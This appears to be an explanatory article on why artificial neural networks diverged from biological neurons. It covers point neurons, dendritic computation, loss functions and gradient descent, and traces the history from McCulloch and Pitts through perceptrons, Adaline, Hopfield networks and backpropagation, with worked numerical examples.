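# Why neural-network research departs from biological realism: objective functions, gradient descent and task performance

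## What biological realism means and what a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units, with adjustable numbers called weights that set how strongly one unit influences another. The first such networks, in the 1940s, were models of nerve cells, and people still describe the newest ones in words borrowed from biology. But the networks that now label photographs, translate and write software share little with a brain, and most of the engineers who build them do not try to make them more like one. A common explanation is that engineers train networks to score well at a task, and the score does not measure how much the network resembles a brain.

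### The neuron and the unit

A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, the branching fibres that spread from the cell body. The signals arrive at synapses, junctions where one cell acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Excitatory synapses push the receiving cell's voltage towards the threshold at which it fires, and inhibitory synapses hold it back. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (2024) describes and then criticises the textbook account, in which these small voltage changes travel passively towards the start of the axon, the cell's output fibre, and add up. If the sum crosses the threshold, the cell fires an action potential, or spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon and triggers transmission to other cells.

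The artificial unit is that account reduced to one line of arithmetic:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the outputs of other units, the w's are the weights (standing in for synapses), and b, the bias, shifts the threshold. The function f is a fixed curve, commonly the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs 1 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.3, the sum is 0.2 and the unit outputs 0.2. If the second weight is −0.4 instead, the sum is −0.4 and the unit outputs 0. Neuroscientists call such a unit a point neuron because it has no extent in space.

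The unit has no extent in time either. A real neuron's output is a train of spikes whose timing can matter, while the unit returns a single number, which people usually read as a firing rate. The larger omission is probably the dendrites. Most of the thousands of excitatory synapses on a neocortical cell lie far from the cell body, where one synapse acting alone has almost no effect on firing, according to *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2016). Several neighbouring synapses acting together, however, can set off a spike within the dendrite itself. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) describes several kinds of dendritic spike. One depends on NMDA receptors, channels that open only when transmitter arrives at a stretch of membrane already partly excited. This spike spreads about 30 micrometres along the branch, lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, and works roughly as a logical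 AND. Calcium spikes, which start in the upper part of the dendritic tree, can make the whole cell fire a burst. Some human dendrites can compute "one or the other but not both" within a single branch, a function for which point neurons classically need an extra layer.

Real neurons also come in different types. Some excite their targets and others inhibit them, a division known as Dale's principle, whereas an artificial unit can have positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, adds that inhibitory cells alone fall into hundreds of subtypes with different wiring. One large class acts near the cell body and limits firing. Another acts on the dendrites, and a third mostly inhibits the second class, which frees the dendrites from inhibition. The units in a standard artificial layer are interchangeable, and their wiring diagram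 usually stays fixed during training. In living tissue, the small spines that carry many synapses grow and disappear as an animal learns.

Two studies have estimated how much computation the point neuron leaves out. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of one large cortical cell turns input into output. This took a network five to eight layers deep, but one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough when they removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model. Aizenbud and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained a network of the same size to copy each cell model and used the copy's error as an index of the cell's complexity. Human cells were significantly more complex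 than rat cells, mainly because of their larger and more branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors. Both studies used simulated cells, and a mapping that is hard to copy need not be useful, so they measure the simplification without showing that it does any harm.

Every model leaves out some biological detail. A model with dendrites still lacks most of the cell's chemistry, and a model with the chemistry lacks something else. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, argues that the phrase "biologically plausible" is often empty for this reason, because any component of a mechanism breaks down into further components and no level of description is the truly biological one. He recommends that researchers name the findings a model ought to account for and then compare rival models on them. On that advice, biological realism is best treated as several questions about how closely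 a model's units, wiring, activity and way of learning match measurements of nervous systems. The answers can differ for the same model. For example, an image-recognition network can consist wholly of point neurons and still contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the first visual area of the cortex do.

### Objective function, learning rule, architecture

The designer of a neural network has to choose what it should achieve, how its weights will change, and how its units connect. Everything else about the finished network, including what each unit responds to, results from training. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) call the three choices the objective function, the learning rule and the architecture, and propose that neuroscientists study brains in the same terms, though whether brains have objective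 functions at all is disputed.

The architecture determines how many units there are, which units feed into which others, and what function f they apply. In a convolutional network, the design that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position.

The objective function turns the network's behaviour into a single number that training is meant to improve. When lower is better, the number is called the loss, written L. A network that labels photographs assigns a probability to every possible label, and the usual loss for one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. L is the average over many photographs. The network's properties can influence its training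 only through their effect on L.

A learning rule is the recipe by which the weights change. Nearly all of today's networks use some form of gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put. This is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, written ∂L/∂w, and the gradient is the list of all the slopes. Every weight then moves a little against its own slope:

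w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The arrow means "becomes", and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Together, these small changes move the network in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from its current state.

A network with one weight illustrates gradient descent. Let the output be y = wx, with input x = 2, a desired output of 1, and the squared error (y − 1)² as the loss. If w starts at 0.2, the output is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(y − 1)x, or −2.4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44, the output rises to 0.88, and the loss drops to about 0.014. But the slope is accurate only near the current weight, so a larger step can overshoot. With η = 0.25 and the same starting weight, w becomes 0.8, the output rises to 1.6, and the loss is 0.36 again.

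Large networks repeat this step many thousands of times over billions of weights. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical by finding every slope in one backward sweep from the output. According to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), neuroscientists had concentrated on the detail of neural codes, dynamics and circuits, while machine learning mostly did without designing such things, in favour of "brute force optimization of a cost function" (another name for the objective).

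### Two purposes and two tests

People build neural networks to perform tasks and to explain the brain. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two goals. Engineers want a network that performs a task better than earlier ones, or with less computation or fewer examples. They welcome better-than-human performance and don't require biological plausibility. For neuroscientists, correspondence with the brain comes first.

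Engineers test a network by counting how many new photographs it labels correctly. Neuroscientists use several other tests. One common method is to record neurons while an animal looks at a set of images, run the same images through the network, and find the weighted mixture of the network's units that best predicts each neuron's response. The accuracy of these predictions is called the network's neural predictivity. Another method, representational similarity analysis, tests whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. A third method is to compare behaviour, since a good model of human vision should make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

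A network can pass the engineer's test and do poorly on the others. Celeghin and colleagues report that convolutional networks recognise objects with human-like accuracy and even confuse roughly the same categories as people do. However, the networks make errors on different images, rely more on texture, and cope worse with noise or partly hidden objects. Conversely, a network can be a respectable model of memory but of no use to an engineer. *Constructing functional models from biophysically-detailed neurons* (2022) describes a network of simulated pyramidal cells (the main excitatory cells of the cortex), with realistic synapses, that held an item in memory over a delay about as well as a pigeon.

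One network can still serve both purposes. In *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2016) trained networks on tasks that laboratory animals perform, because training specifies the desired output but not how the network produces it. The trained network's solution is then a hypothesis about how the animal's circuit might work, which experimenters can test.

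### The argument and its rival

The usual explanation for why networks departed from the brain relies on the same openness about how a task is done. Gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, and an ordinary loss contains no term for spikes, dendrites or Dale's principle. A brain-like feature should therefore last only if it improves the score, if somebody builds it in, or by luck. The explanation also has to cover researchers' choices, because gradient descent cannot add a dendrite to a point neuron. A researcher has to add it, and researchers tend to keep the designs that score best.

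Evidence could weaken the claim in this form. If brain-like features reliably raised scores and engineers still left them out, something else would have to explain the omission, such as habit or the hardware of the day. If networks came to resemble brains in ways that raising scores did not require, the claim would be incomplete at best.

In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the point neurons in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with units that have several dendritic branches. Each branch applies its own nonlinear function f before the results are added. They reduced the number of neurons to keep the total number of weights the same, then trained both versions on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The branched version performed about as well as the original, but not meaningfully better, as long as it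 kept at least a quarter of the original's neurons. The same was true when they removed 85% of the weights from both versions. An earlier study by Chavlis and Poirazi had found that dendritic networks use their weights markedly better, but Wu and colleagues, including Poirazi, attribute much of the advantage reported in such work to sparse wiring.

The branches did reduce traffic between neurons. Fetching a number from memory can use some 64,000 times as much energy as adding two numbers, and brains also devote a lot of resources to long-distance wiring. A score that counts only correct labels therefore gives an engineer no reason to add dendrites, but one that also penalized energy use might. This fits the argument, and it shows that the case for adding a biological feature depends on what the score measures. Etter's survey describes a similar case, in which networks that follow Dale's principle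 can train as efficiently as networks that don't, provided the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals centred and evenly scaled. Efficiency alone therefore gives no reason to follow the principle.

Others agree that the score drives everything but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. As a task gets harder, fewer networks of a given size can do it, so two systems that both succeed, one shaped by evolution and one by gradient descent, are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins proposed this informally in 2024 as the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since turned it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*, and conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

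The theorems compare two networks layer by layer. Two layers align weakly if a linear map plus a constant shift turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. They align strongly if individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units in a layer that any solution must use. They prove that if two networks align weakly at two neighbouring layers, and the task requires every unit in the earlier layer, then the networks align strongly at that earlier layer. The intuition for rectifier units is that each one puts a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove a kink, so the kinks of the two networks must coincide. A second set of theorems shows that weak alignment at the last layer extends back to all the earlier ones.

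These theorems apply to pairs of artificial networks with similar layered designs and no surplus units. It is an open question whether a cortex or a large commercial network comes close to that description, and extending the theorems to brains relies on similarities that experimenters have already found. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) raises a similar concern. Many architectures can approximate any function, so in principle a network could solve a task with any algorithm, and there is no obvious reason for it to learn the brain's. Architecture appears to influence which algorithm a network learns. On the same kind of sequence-memory task, a plain recurrent network (one whose units feed back on one another) learns a solution like the one in prefrontal cortex, while a recurrent network with a separate memory store learns one more like that of the hippocampus.

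The two positions disagree about activity, meaning what the units in each layer respond to. The contravariance theorems concern only activity and give no reason to expect dendrites, spikes or a brain-like learning rule, so the argument from the score could be right about those features even if the theorems apply fully to brains. Which position is right about activity depends on how many different ways there are to do a hard task well.

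## 1943–1985: Networks conceived as models of the brain

The earliest artificial neural networks were theories of the brain. Researchers chose units and wiring that agreed with the physiology of the time, then worked out what the network could do. Adjusting weights to reduce a measured error came largely from the engineering of electronic filters and predictors.

### Nets that compute logic

Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, wanted to know what a net of nerve cells could compute. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they made five simplifying assumptions. A neuron fires fully or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same moment. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only significant delay is at the synapse. The structure of the net never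 changes.

A neuron of this kind with two inputs and a threshold of two computes AND. With a threshold of one, it computes OR, and an inhibitory input adds "but not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that for every logical expression about earlier inputs there is a net that computes it, provided the expression does not require a neuron to fire when nothing has excited it. One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly feels warm, and only a longer touch feels cold. In their net, the neuron for warmth fires if the cold receptor was active for one time step and then stopped. The neuron for cold fires if the receptor stayed active for two time steps.

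McCulloch and Pitts knew that the fixed structure of their nets was unrealistic, since learning changes the nervous system permanently. They showed that a fixed net containing a loop, in which activity keeps circulating, can imitate a net whose synapses change, but they did not offer this as an explanation of learning. Someone still had to work out every connection by hand. They also pointed out that many different nets produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which net produced it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the brain from a network that merely does the same task.

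### Learning from activity

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed how a net might change with experience. He suggested that if cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A more effective at firing B. He had no direct evidence for this but needed it to explain how a passing pattern of activity could leave a lasting memory. Hebb wrote no equation, but people now usually write his rule as a weight change proportional to the input times the output. The rule is local, meaning it uses only signals available at the connection it changes. It does not compare the output with a correct answer, and in its simplest form nothing limits how large the weights can grow.

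Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, took much of his inspiration from Hebb. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he described "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine". He objected that models built on logic needed more precise wiring than any brain has, and he wired his own largely at random. Points on an artificial retina connect at random to association units, which fire when their summed input reaches a threshold and send their output to response units. Association units gain strength when active. If the experimenter forces the right response during training, that response becomes more likely when a similar picture appears.

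Rosenblatt wanted to predict the perceptron's learning curves from six quantities that a physiologist could in principle measure, such as the threshold and the number of excitatory connections per unit. His equations implied that the perceptron could memorise patterns of random dots but not generalise from them. If the pictures came from distinct classes, such as squares and circles, it would eventually do as well on new examples as on old ones. He expected it to fail on relations, such as naming the object to the left of a square.

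Although Rosenblatt presented this as a model of the brain, he gave up some realism to make it easier to analyse. He considered two ways for response units to feed back to association units, and for most of his analysis he assumed the one that seemed less anatomically plausible. He also considered a version in which each association unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, roughly as Dale's principle requires. It performed similarly to the unrestricted version but was less efficient.

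*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I, which Rosenblatt's group built. The machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and 8 response units. Electric motors turned the adjustable resistors that stored the weights. The connections from sensors to association units were random and fixed, so learning changed only the connections from association units to response units. In 1960 Rosenblatt published an error-correcting rule that changes the weights of these connections only when the response is wrong. He proved that if some setting of the weights gives all the right answers, the rule will reach such a setting in a finite number of steps.

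### An error measure from engineering

The Stanford engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published another error-correcting rule in the same year, independently of Rosenblatt. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960), they called their circuit a neuron because it resembled a model by the mathematician John von Neumann. Their stated aim was to minimise the average number of errors, and their theory came from Widrow's earlier work on systems that predict signals.

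Their machine, the Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), was about the size of a lunch pail. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches, and the machine multiplied each of the sixteen inputs, all +1 or −1, by a weight and added up the results. A seventeenth weight set the threshold. The operator set the desired output with another switch, and a meter showed the error, which was the desired output minus the weighted sum. The slope of the squared error with respect to any weight is −2 times the error times that weight's input. Since every input is +1 or −1, all seventeen slopes have the same size and differ only in sign. The operator could therefore follow the gradient without calculating anything, by turning each weight's knob the same distance in the direction that reduced the error. To remove an error of 0.34 completely, the operator changed each weight by 0.02, then moved on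 to the next pattern.

Widrow and Hoff also worked out how much training this needed. In one test they used 100 noisy versions of the letters X, T, C and J on a three-by-three grid. The best weights misclassified 12 of them. Weights learned from only ten patterns misclassified between 19 and 28, on average about 92% more than the best weights, while their theory predicted 100% more.

They wanted the circuit to give fewer wrong answers, but the procedure reduced a substitute measure. The circuit produced its answer by applying a threshold that turned a sum into +1 or −1, while the procedure reduced the squared error of the sum before the threshold. They argued that this error and the number of wrong answers normally rise and fall together, but conceded that some other setting might give fewer wrong answers.

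The three rules are easiest to compare on one example. Let x be an input, s the weighted sum, y the output after the threshold (+1 or −1), d the desired output and η the learning rate. Suppose two inputs are both 1, with weights 0.6 and 0.2 and no bias, so that s is 0.8 and y is +1. With η = 0.1, each weight changes as follows:

| Rule | Update | Uses a target? | Minimises a stated error? | Change if d = +1 | Change if d = −1 |
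|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb | w ← w + ηxy | No | No | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Perceptron | w ← w + η(d − y)x | Yes | No; it stops when all answers are right | 0 | −0.20 |
| Least mean squares (Widrow and Hoff) | w ← w + η(d − s)x | Yes | Yes, the average of (d − s)² | +0.02 | −0.18 |

Hebb's rule strengthens the connections even when the network's answer is wrong. The least-mean-squares rule reduces the difference between the weighted sum of the inputs and a target value, so it keeps adjusting the connections after the answer is right, for example when the sum is 0.8 and the target is 1. Later textbooks describe the perceptron rule as reducing an error too, roughly how far the sum lies on the wrong side of the threshold, but Rosenblatt's guarantee that the rule would find a solution if one existed did not depend on that error.

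### Why hidden layers stayed out of reach

A single unit cannot compute "one or the other but not both". Suppose each input is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when only one input is on, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Two hidden units solve the problem. One computes OR, the other computes AND, and the output unit fires when OR is active and AND is not.

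Those weights are easy to set by hand, but none of the three rules could reliably find them. Hebb's rule would change the hidden units according to whatever they happened to respond to. The two error-correcting rules need a desired output for every unit they train, and hidden units have none. If the final answer is wrong, the error could come from the OR unit, the AND unit or the output unit. Working out how much each connection contributed to an error is called the credit assignment problem.

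Thresholds made hidden units harder to train. A slight change to a hidden unit's weight usually leaves the unit's output unchanged, so the slope of the final error is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to adjust the weight. Widrow and Hoff avoided the threshold by measuring the error just before it, which works only for a unit whose target is known. They had expected networks of Adalines to be no harder to train than single ones. Widrow's group later trained several Adalines together, but these fed an output unit with fixed logic.

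Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved such limits mathematically in *Perceptrons*. They studied machines that make many small tests on a picture and compare the weighted sum of the results with a threshold. They proved that if each test sees only a region of limited width, no choice of weights, and therefore no learning rule, can make the machine tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at its left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at its right end, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces again. Each change on its own must raise the sum above the threshold. Because the figure is too long for any test to see both ends, the effects of the two changes add, so making both raises the sum higher still and the machine wrongly reports a single piece. This is the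 same contradiction as in "one or the other but not both".

They extended the result to tests that each look at a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. On a 100-by-100 grid with opposite edges joined, some tests would have to look at many hundreds of points. For certain other tasks, suitable weights exist, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

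None of this shows that networks with trainable hidden layers would fail. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion on that, an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. But in the fuller passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, they called confirming or rejecting the judgment an important research problem and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem". Papert recalled in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988) that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had demonstrated much less. He also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research.

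The book probably gets too much of the blame for what followed. By Minsky and Papert's account, perhaps a hundred groups had already experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results, because the machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones. Olazaran describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened some twenty years later.

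### The neocognitron and the Hopfield network

Minsky and Papert had also argued that a machine can learn quickly only if it starts with a good deal of suitable structure. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, took such structure from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and complex cells respond to an edge at a particular angle over a range of places. Fukushima's neocognitron, published in 1980, alternates layers modelled on the two kinds. Its S-cells detect a feature in one small patch of the layer below. Each C-cell collects signals from S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, so it keeps responding when the feature shifts a little. After several such stages, cells in the top layer respond to a whole shape almost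 wherever it appears.

The neocognitron learned by local competition. When a pattern arrived, only the S-cell that responded most strongly in its neighbourhood strengthened its active input connections. Cells that detected the same feature elsewhere in the image then changed their connections in the same way, a step with no known counterpart in the brain. The competition led different cells to specialise in different features, which Hebb's rule alone does not ensure. In Fukushima's simulation, the network learned without labels to separate the digits 0 to 4 on a 16-by-16 grid.

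Fukushima's neocognitron was a deep network trained one layer after another. But its learning rule did not use errors at the output to adjust the lower layers, so those layers did not learn features specifically for the final task. When Fukushima and colleagues applied the design to handwritten digits in 1983, they had to choose by hand what the cells in each layer should learn to detect. Convolutional networks later adopted the layered design but not the learning rule.

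John Hopfield, a physicist, borrowed from the theory of magnets instead. In his 1982 network every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. Storing a pattern takes one step of a Hebb-like rule: if two units have the same value in the pattern, the weight between them rises by 1, and if they differ, it falls by 1. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and updates its units one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted sum. With s standing for the units' values, +1 or −1, Hopfield defined an energy

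E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

and showed that no update can raise it. The activity therefore settles into a low point, usually a stored pattern if there are not too many of them. For example, storing (+1, +1, −1) in three units gives w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1. If the network starts at (+1, −1, −1), unit 2 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and flips to +1. This restores the pattern, and the energy drops from 1 to −3.

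The energy in Hopfield's network resembles a loss, but it falls as the activity changes while the weights stay fixed, and recall uses no target output. It measures how well the activity agrees with the weights, whatever patterns they hold. The network has no hidden units to train, since every unit is part of the pattern. A network of N units could hold only about 0.15N patterns before recall became unreliable. Its connections had the same weight in both directions, unlike those between real neurons. When Hopfield removed one direction of each connection, the network still settled into stable states, though with more errors.

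### The field around 1985

By the mid-1980s, researchers had several networks recognisably inspired by the brain, all of them small. Funding and commercial interest had gone to programs that manipulate symbols, above all expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The least-mean-squares rule had spread, but mainly in signal processing, for jobs such as cancelling echoes on telephone lines. Papert recalled that in late 1985 he knew work on networks was growing, but would not have believed how soon it would dominate discussion of artificial intelligence.

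In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a learning rule that could train hidden units towards a goal. It applied to the Boltzmann machine, a relative of Hopfield's network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. The network had to settle many times for each small change of the weights, which made it very slow even on toy problems. Backpropagation, which uses a single backward sweep instead, did not become widely known until 1986.

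## 1986–1991: Backpropagation and the objection that brains cannot do it

Backpropagation gave hidden units the error signal that earlier learning rules could not supply. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who popularized it in 1986, also wrote that brains probably do not learn by the procedure in its current form.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described backpropagation in a four-page letter to *Nature*. They were not the first to find it. Rosenblatt had written about propagating errors backwards in 1962 but had no working way to do it. According to Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Paul Werbos brought the algorithm to its modern form in 1974 and ran it successfully in simulations. David Parker and Yann LeCun developed their own variants in the 1980s. The 1986 letter attracted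 attention because it showed that hidden units could learn to represent features that nobody had specified.

### Passing the error backwards

The networks of the 1960s used thresholds, which have a slope of zero almost everywhere. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the threshold with the logistic function, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unit's weighted sum s increases. A slight change to any weight then slightly changes the output. The slope f′(s) is easy to compute from the unit's output y, because it equals y(1 − y).

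Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from unit i to unit j, sⱼ for the weighted sum that unit j receives, yⱼ for its output, and tⱼ for the target if j is an output unit. For one training example the loss is

L = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − tⱼ)²

where the ½ is there only to cancel a 2 later on. The derivation starts at the output. If yⱼ rises by a tiny amount, L changes by (yⱼ − tⱼ) times that amount. And yⱼ itself responds to sⱼ with slope f′(sⱼ). Multiplying the two gives the unit's error signal, written δⱼ (delta), which is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's summed input:

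δⱼ = (yⱼ − tⱼ) f′(sⱼ)

The slope for any weight into unit j now takes one more multiplication. Raising wᵢⱼ slightly raises sⱼ by that amount times yᵢ, the signal on the connection, so

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δⱼ yᵢ

For a network with no hidden layer and no curve f, this is the rule that Widrow and Hoff's operator followed with his knobs.

A hidden unit has no target to compare its output with. But it can affect the loss only through the units it feeds, and their error signals are already available. If hidden unit i raises its output slightly, each unit j above it receives a change of wᵢⱼ times as much, and the loss responds to that change with slope δⱼ. Adding up all the routes and multiplying by the hidden unit's own slope gives

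δᵢ = f′(sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ δⱼ

The same formula then applies to the next layer down, and so on to the input. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the output backward so that no quantity is computed twice.

The smallest network with a hidden unit is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. Suppose the units are linear, so f′ is 1 everywhere and can be omitted. Let the input be 1, the first weight w₁ = 0.5, the second weight w₂ = 0.8, and the target 1.

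In the forward pass, the hidden unit's activity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The loss is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

The backward pass starts with the output's error signal, which is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The slope for w₂ is that error signal times the hidden activity, −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The hidden unit's error signal is the output's error signal times w₂, −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48. The slope for w₁ is the hidden unit's error signal times the input, which is 1, so it is also −0.48.

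With a step size of 0.5, w₁ becomes 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74 and w₂ becomes 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The output rises to about 0.70 and the loss falls to about 0.044.

Hebb's rule changes each weight in proportion to the activity on its two sides. On the same chain, with the same step size, it adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 to w₁ and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 to w₂. Neither product contains the target, so, unlike backpropagation, Hebb's rule makes the same changes whether the right answer is 1 or 0.

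| Rule | Target | New w₁ | New w₂ | New output | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.044 |
| Hebb | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.053 |
| Backpropagation | 0 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| Hebb | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.228 |

Hebb's rule does nearly as well as backpropagation when the target is 1, but only because that case happened to need a larger output. When the target is 0, Hebb's rule almost triples the loss.

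### Why one backward sweep beats testing each weight

A more obvious way to find a slope is to nudge the weight and measure how the loss changes. If w₁ goes from 0.50 to 0.51 while w₂ stays fixed, the loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.1752. A drop of 0.0048 for a rise of 0.01 means a slope of about −0.48, as before. Nudging w₂ by the same amount gives a slope of about −0.30. This method needs no calculus and no backward path. Maeda, Hirano and Kanata (1995) used a rule of this kind in electronic hardware because using only forward operations keeps the circuit simple.

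Changing one weight at a time to find its slope requires a forward pass for each weight, plus one pass with all the weights unchanged for comparison. The chain takes three passes. A network with a million weights takes a million and one, and since each pass involves about a million multiplications, a single step on a single example takes about a trillion multiplications. Backpropagation uses each weight once on the way forward and at most once on the way back, then needs one more multiplication to get that weight's slope, for a total of about three million. The ratio between the two methods grows with the size of the network, so backpropagation has the greatest advantage in the large networks that engineers later wanted to build.

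Backpropagation requires the computer to keep every unit's activity in memory from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that unit, because the formula for ∂L/∂wᵢⱼ contains yᵢ. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that a recurrent network can be treated as a layered one with a layer for each time step. Training it this way requires storing the whole history of its activity.

### What the hidden units learned

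Rumelhart and colleagues' first demonstration used six input units, each on or off. The output unit had to come on only if the pattern was symmetrical about its centre. No single input is evidence of symmetry on its own, so direct connections from input to output cannot do the task. A network with two hidden units solved it after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns.

In the solution it found, each hidden unit's weights from the left half of the pattern had sizes of about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, and those from the right half mirrored them with opposite signs. The inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore cancel, both hidden units stay off, and the output unit's positive bias switches it on. Any other pattern turns on one of the two hidden units, which suppresses the output. Because the sizes are in the ratio 1:2:4, each of the eight possible half-patterns adds up to a different number,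 so only its mirror image can cancel it.

The other demonstration used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...", given the person and the relationship. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 true statements of this form, and it completed the other four correctly. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, so it contained no information about who was related to whom. Yet after training, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Since the two trees had the same structure, the other units mostly ignored nationality, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other.

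None of these features was in the loss. They arose because a network that has them makes smaller errors.

Nobody had yet proved the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought possible. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change makes the loss worse although a better setting exists further away. In their experience this rarely mattered, because it happened in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more gave gradient descent a way around the minimum. They started training from small random weights, because hidden units that begin identical receive identical error signals and stay identical.

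The departure from biology was already deliberate by 1989, when Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* described the new models as ones that "emphasize computational power rather than biological fidelity". Hinton still thought they resembled the brain much more closely than a conventional computer does, and he hoped that principles learned from them would carry over.

### What a brain would need to run it

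The 1986 letter ends by admitting that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains" and suggesting a search for more plausible ways of doing gradient descent. It does not explain why the procedure is implausible, but others soon did.

The most prominent critic was Francis Crick, who had moved into neuroscience after his work on the structure of DNA. He knew the research well, having co-written a chapter for the same 1986 book in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave their longer account of backpropagation. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but judged most of the networks unrealistic in important respects. He also wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2021).

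The deepest difficulty lies in how the worked example updates w₁, by multiplying the output's error, −0.6, by w₂, 0.8. Any part of a computer program can read w₂ from memory, but in a brain w₂ would be the strength of a synapse from the hidden cell onto the output cell. A signal travelling back to the hidden cell would have to use another fibre with its own synapses. Those synapses would have to equal w₂ and change with it, since the same update moves w₂ from 0.8 to 0.95, and no obvious mechanism makes them match. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

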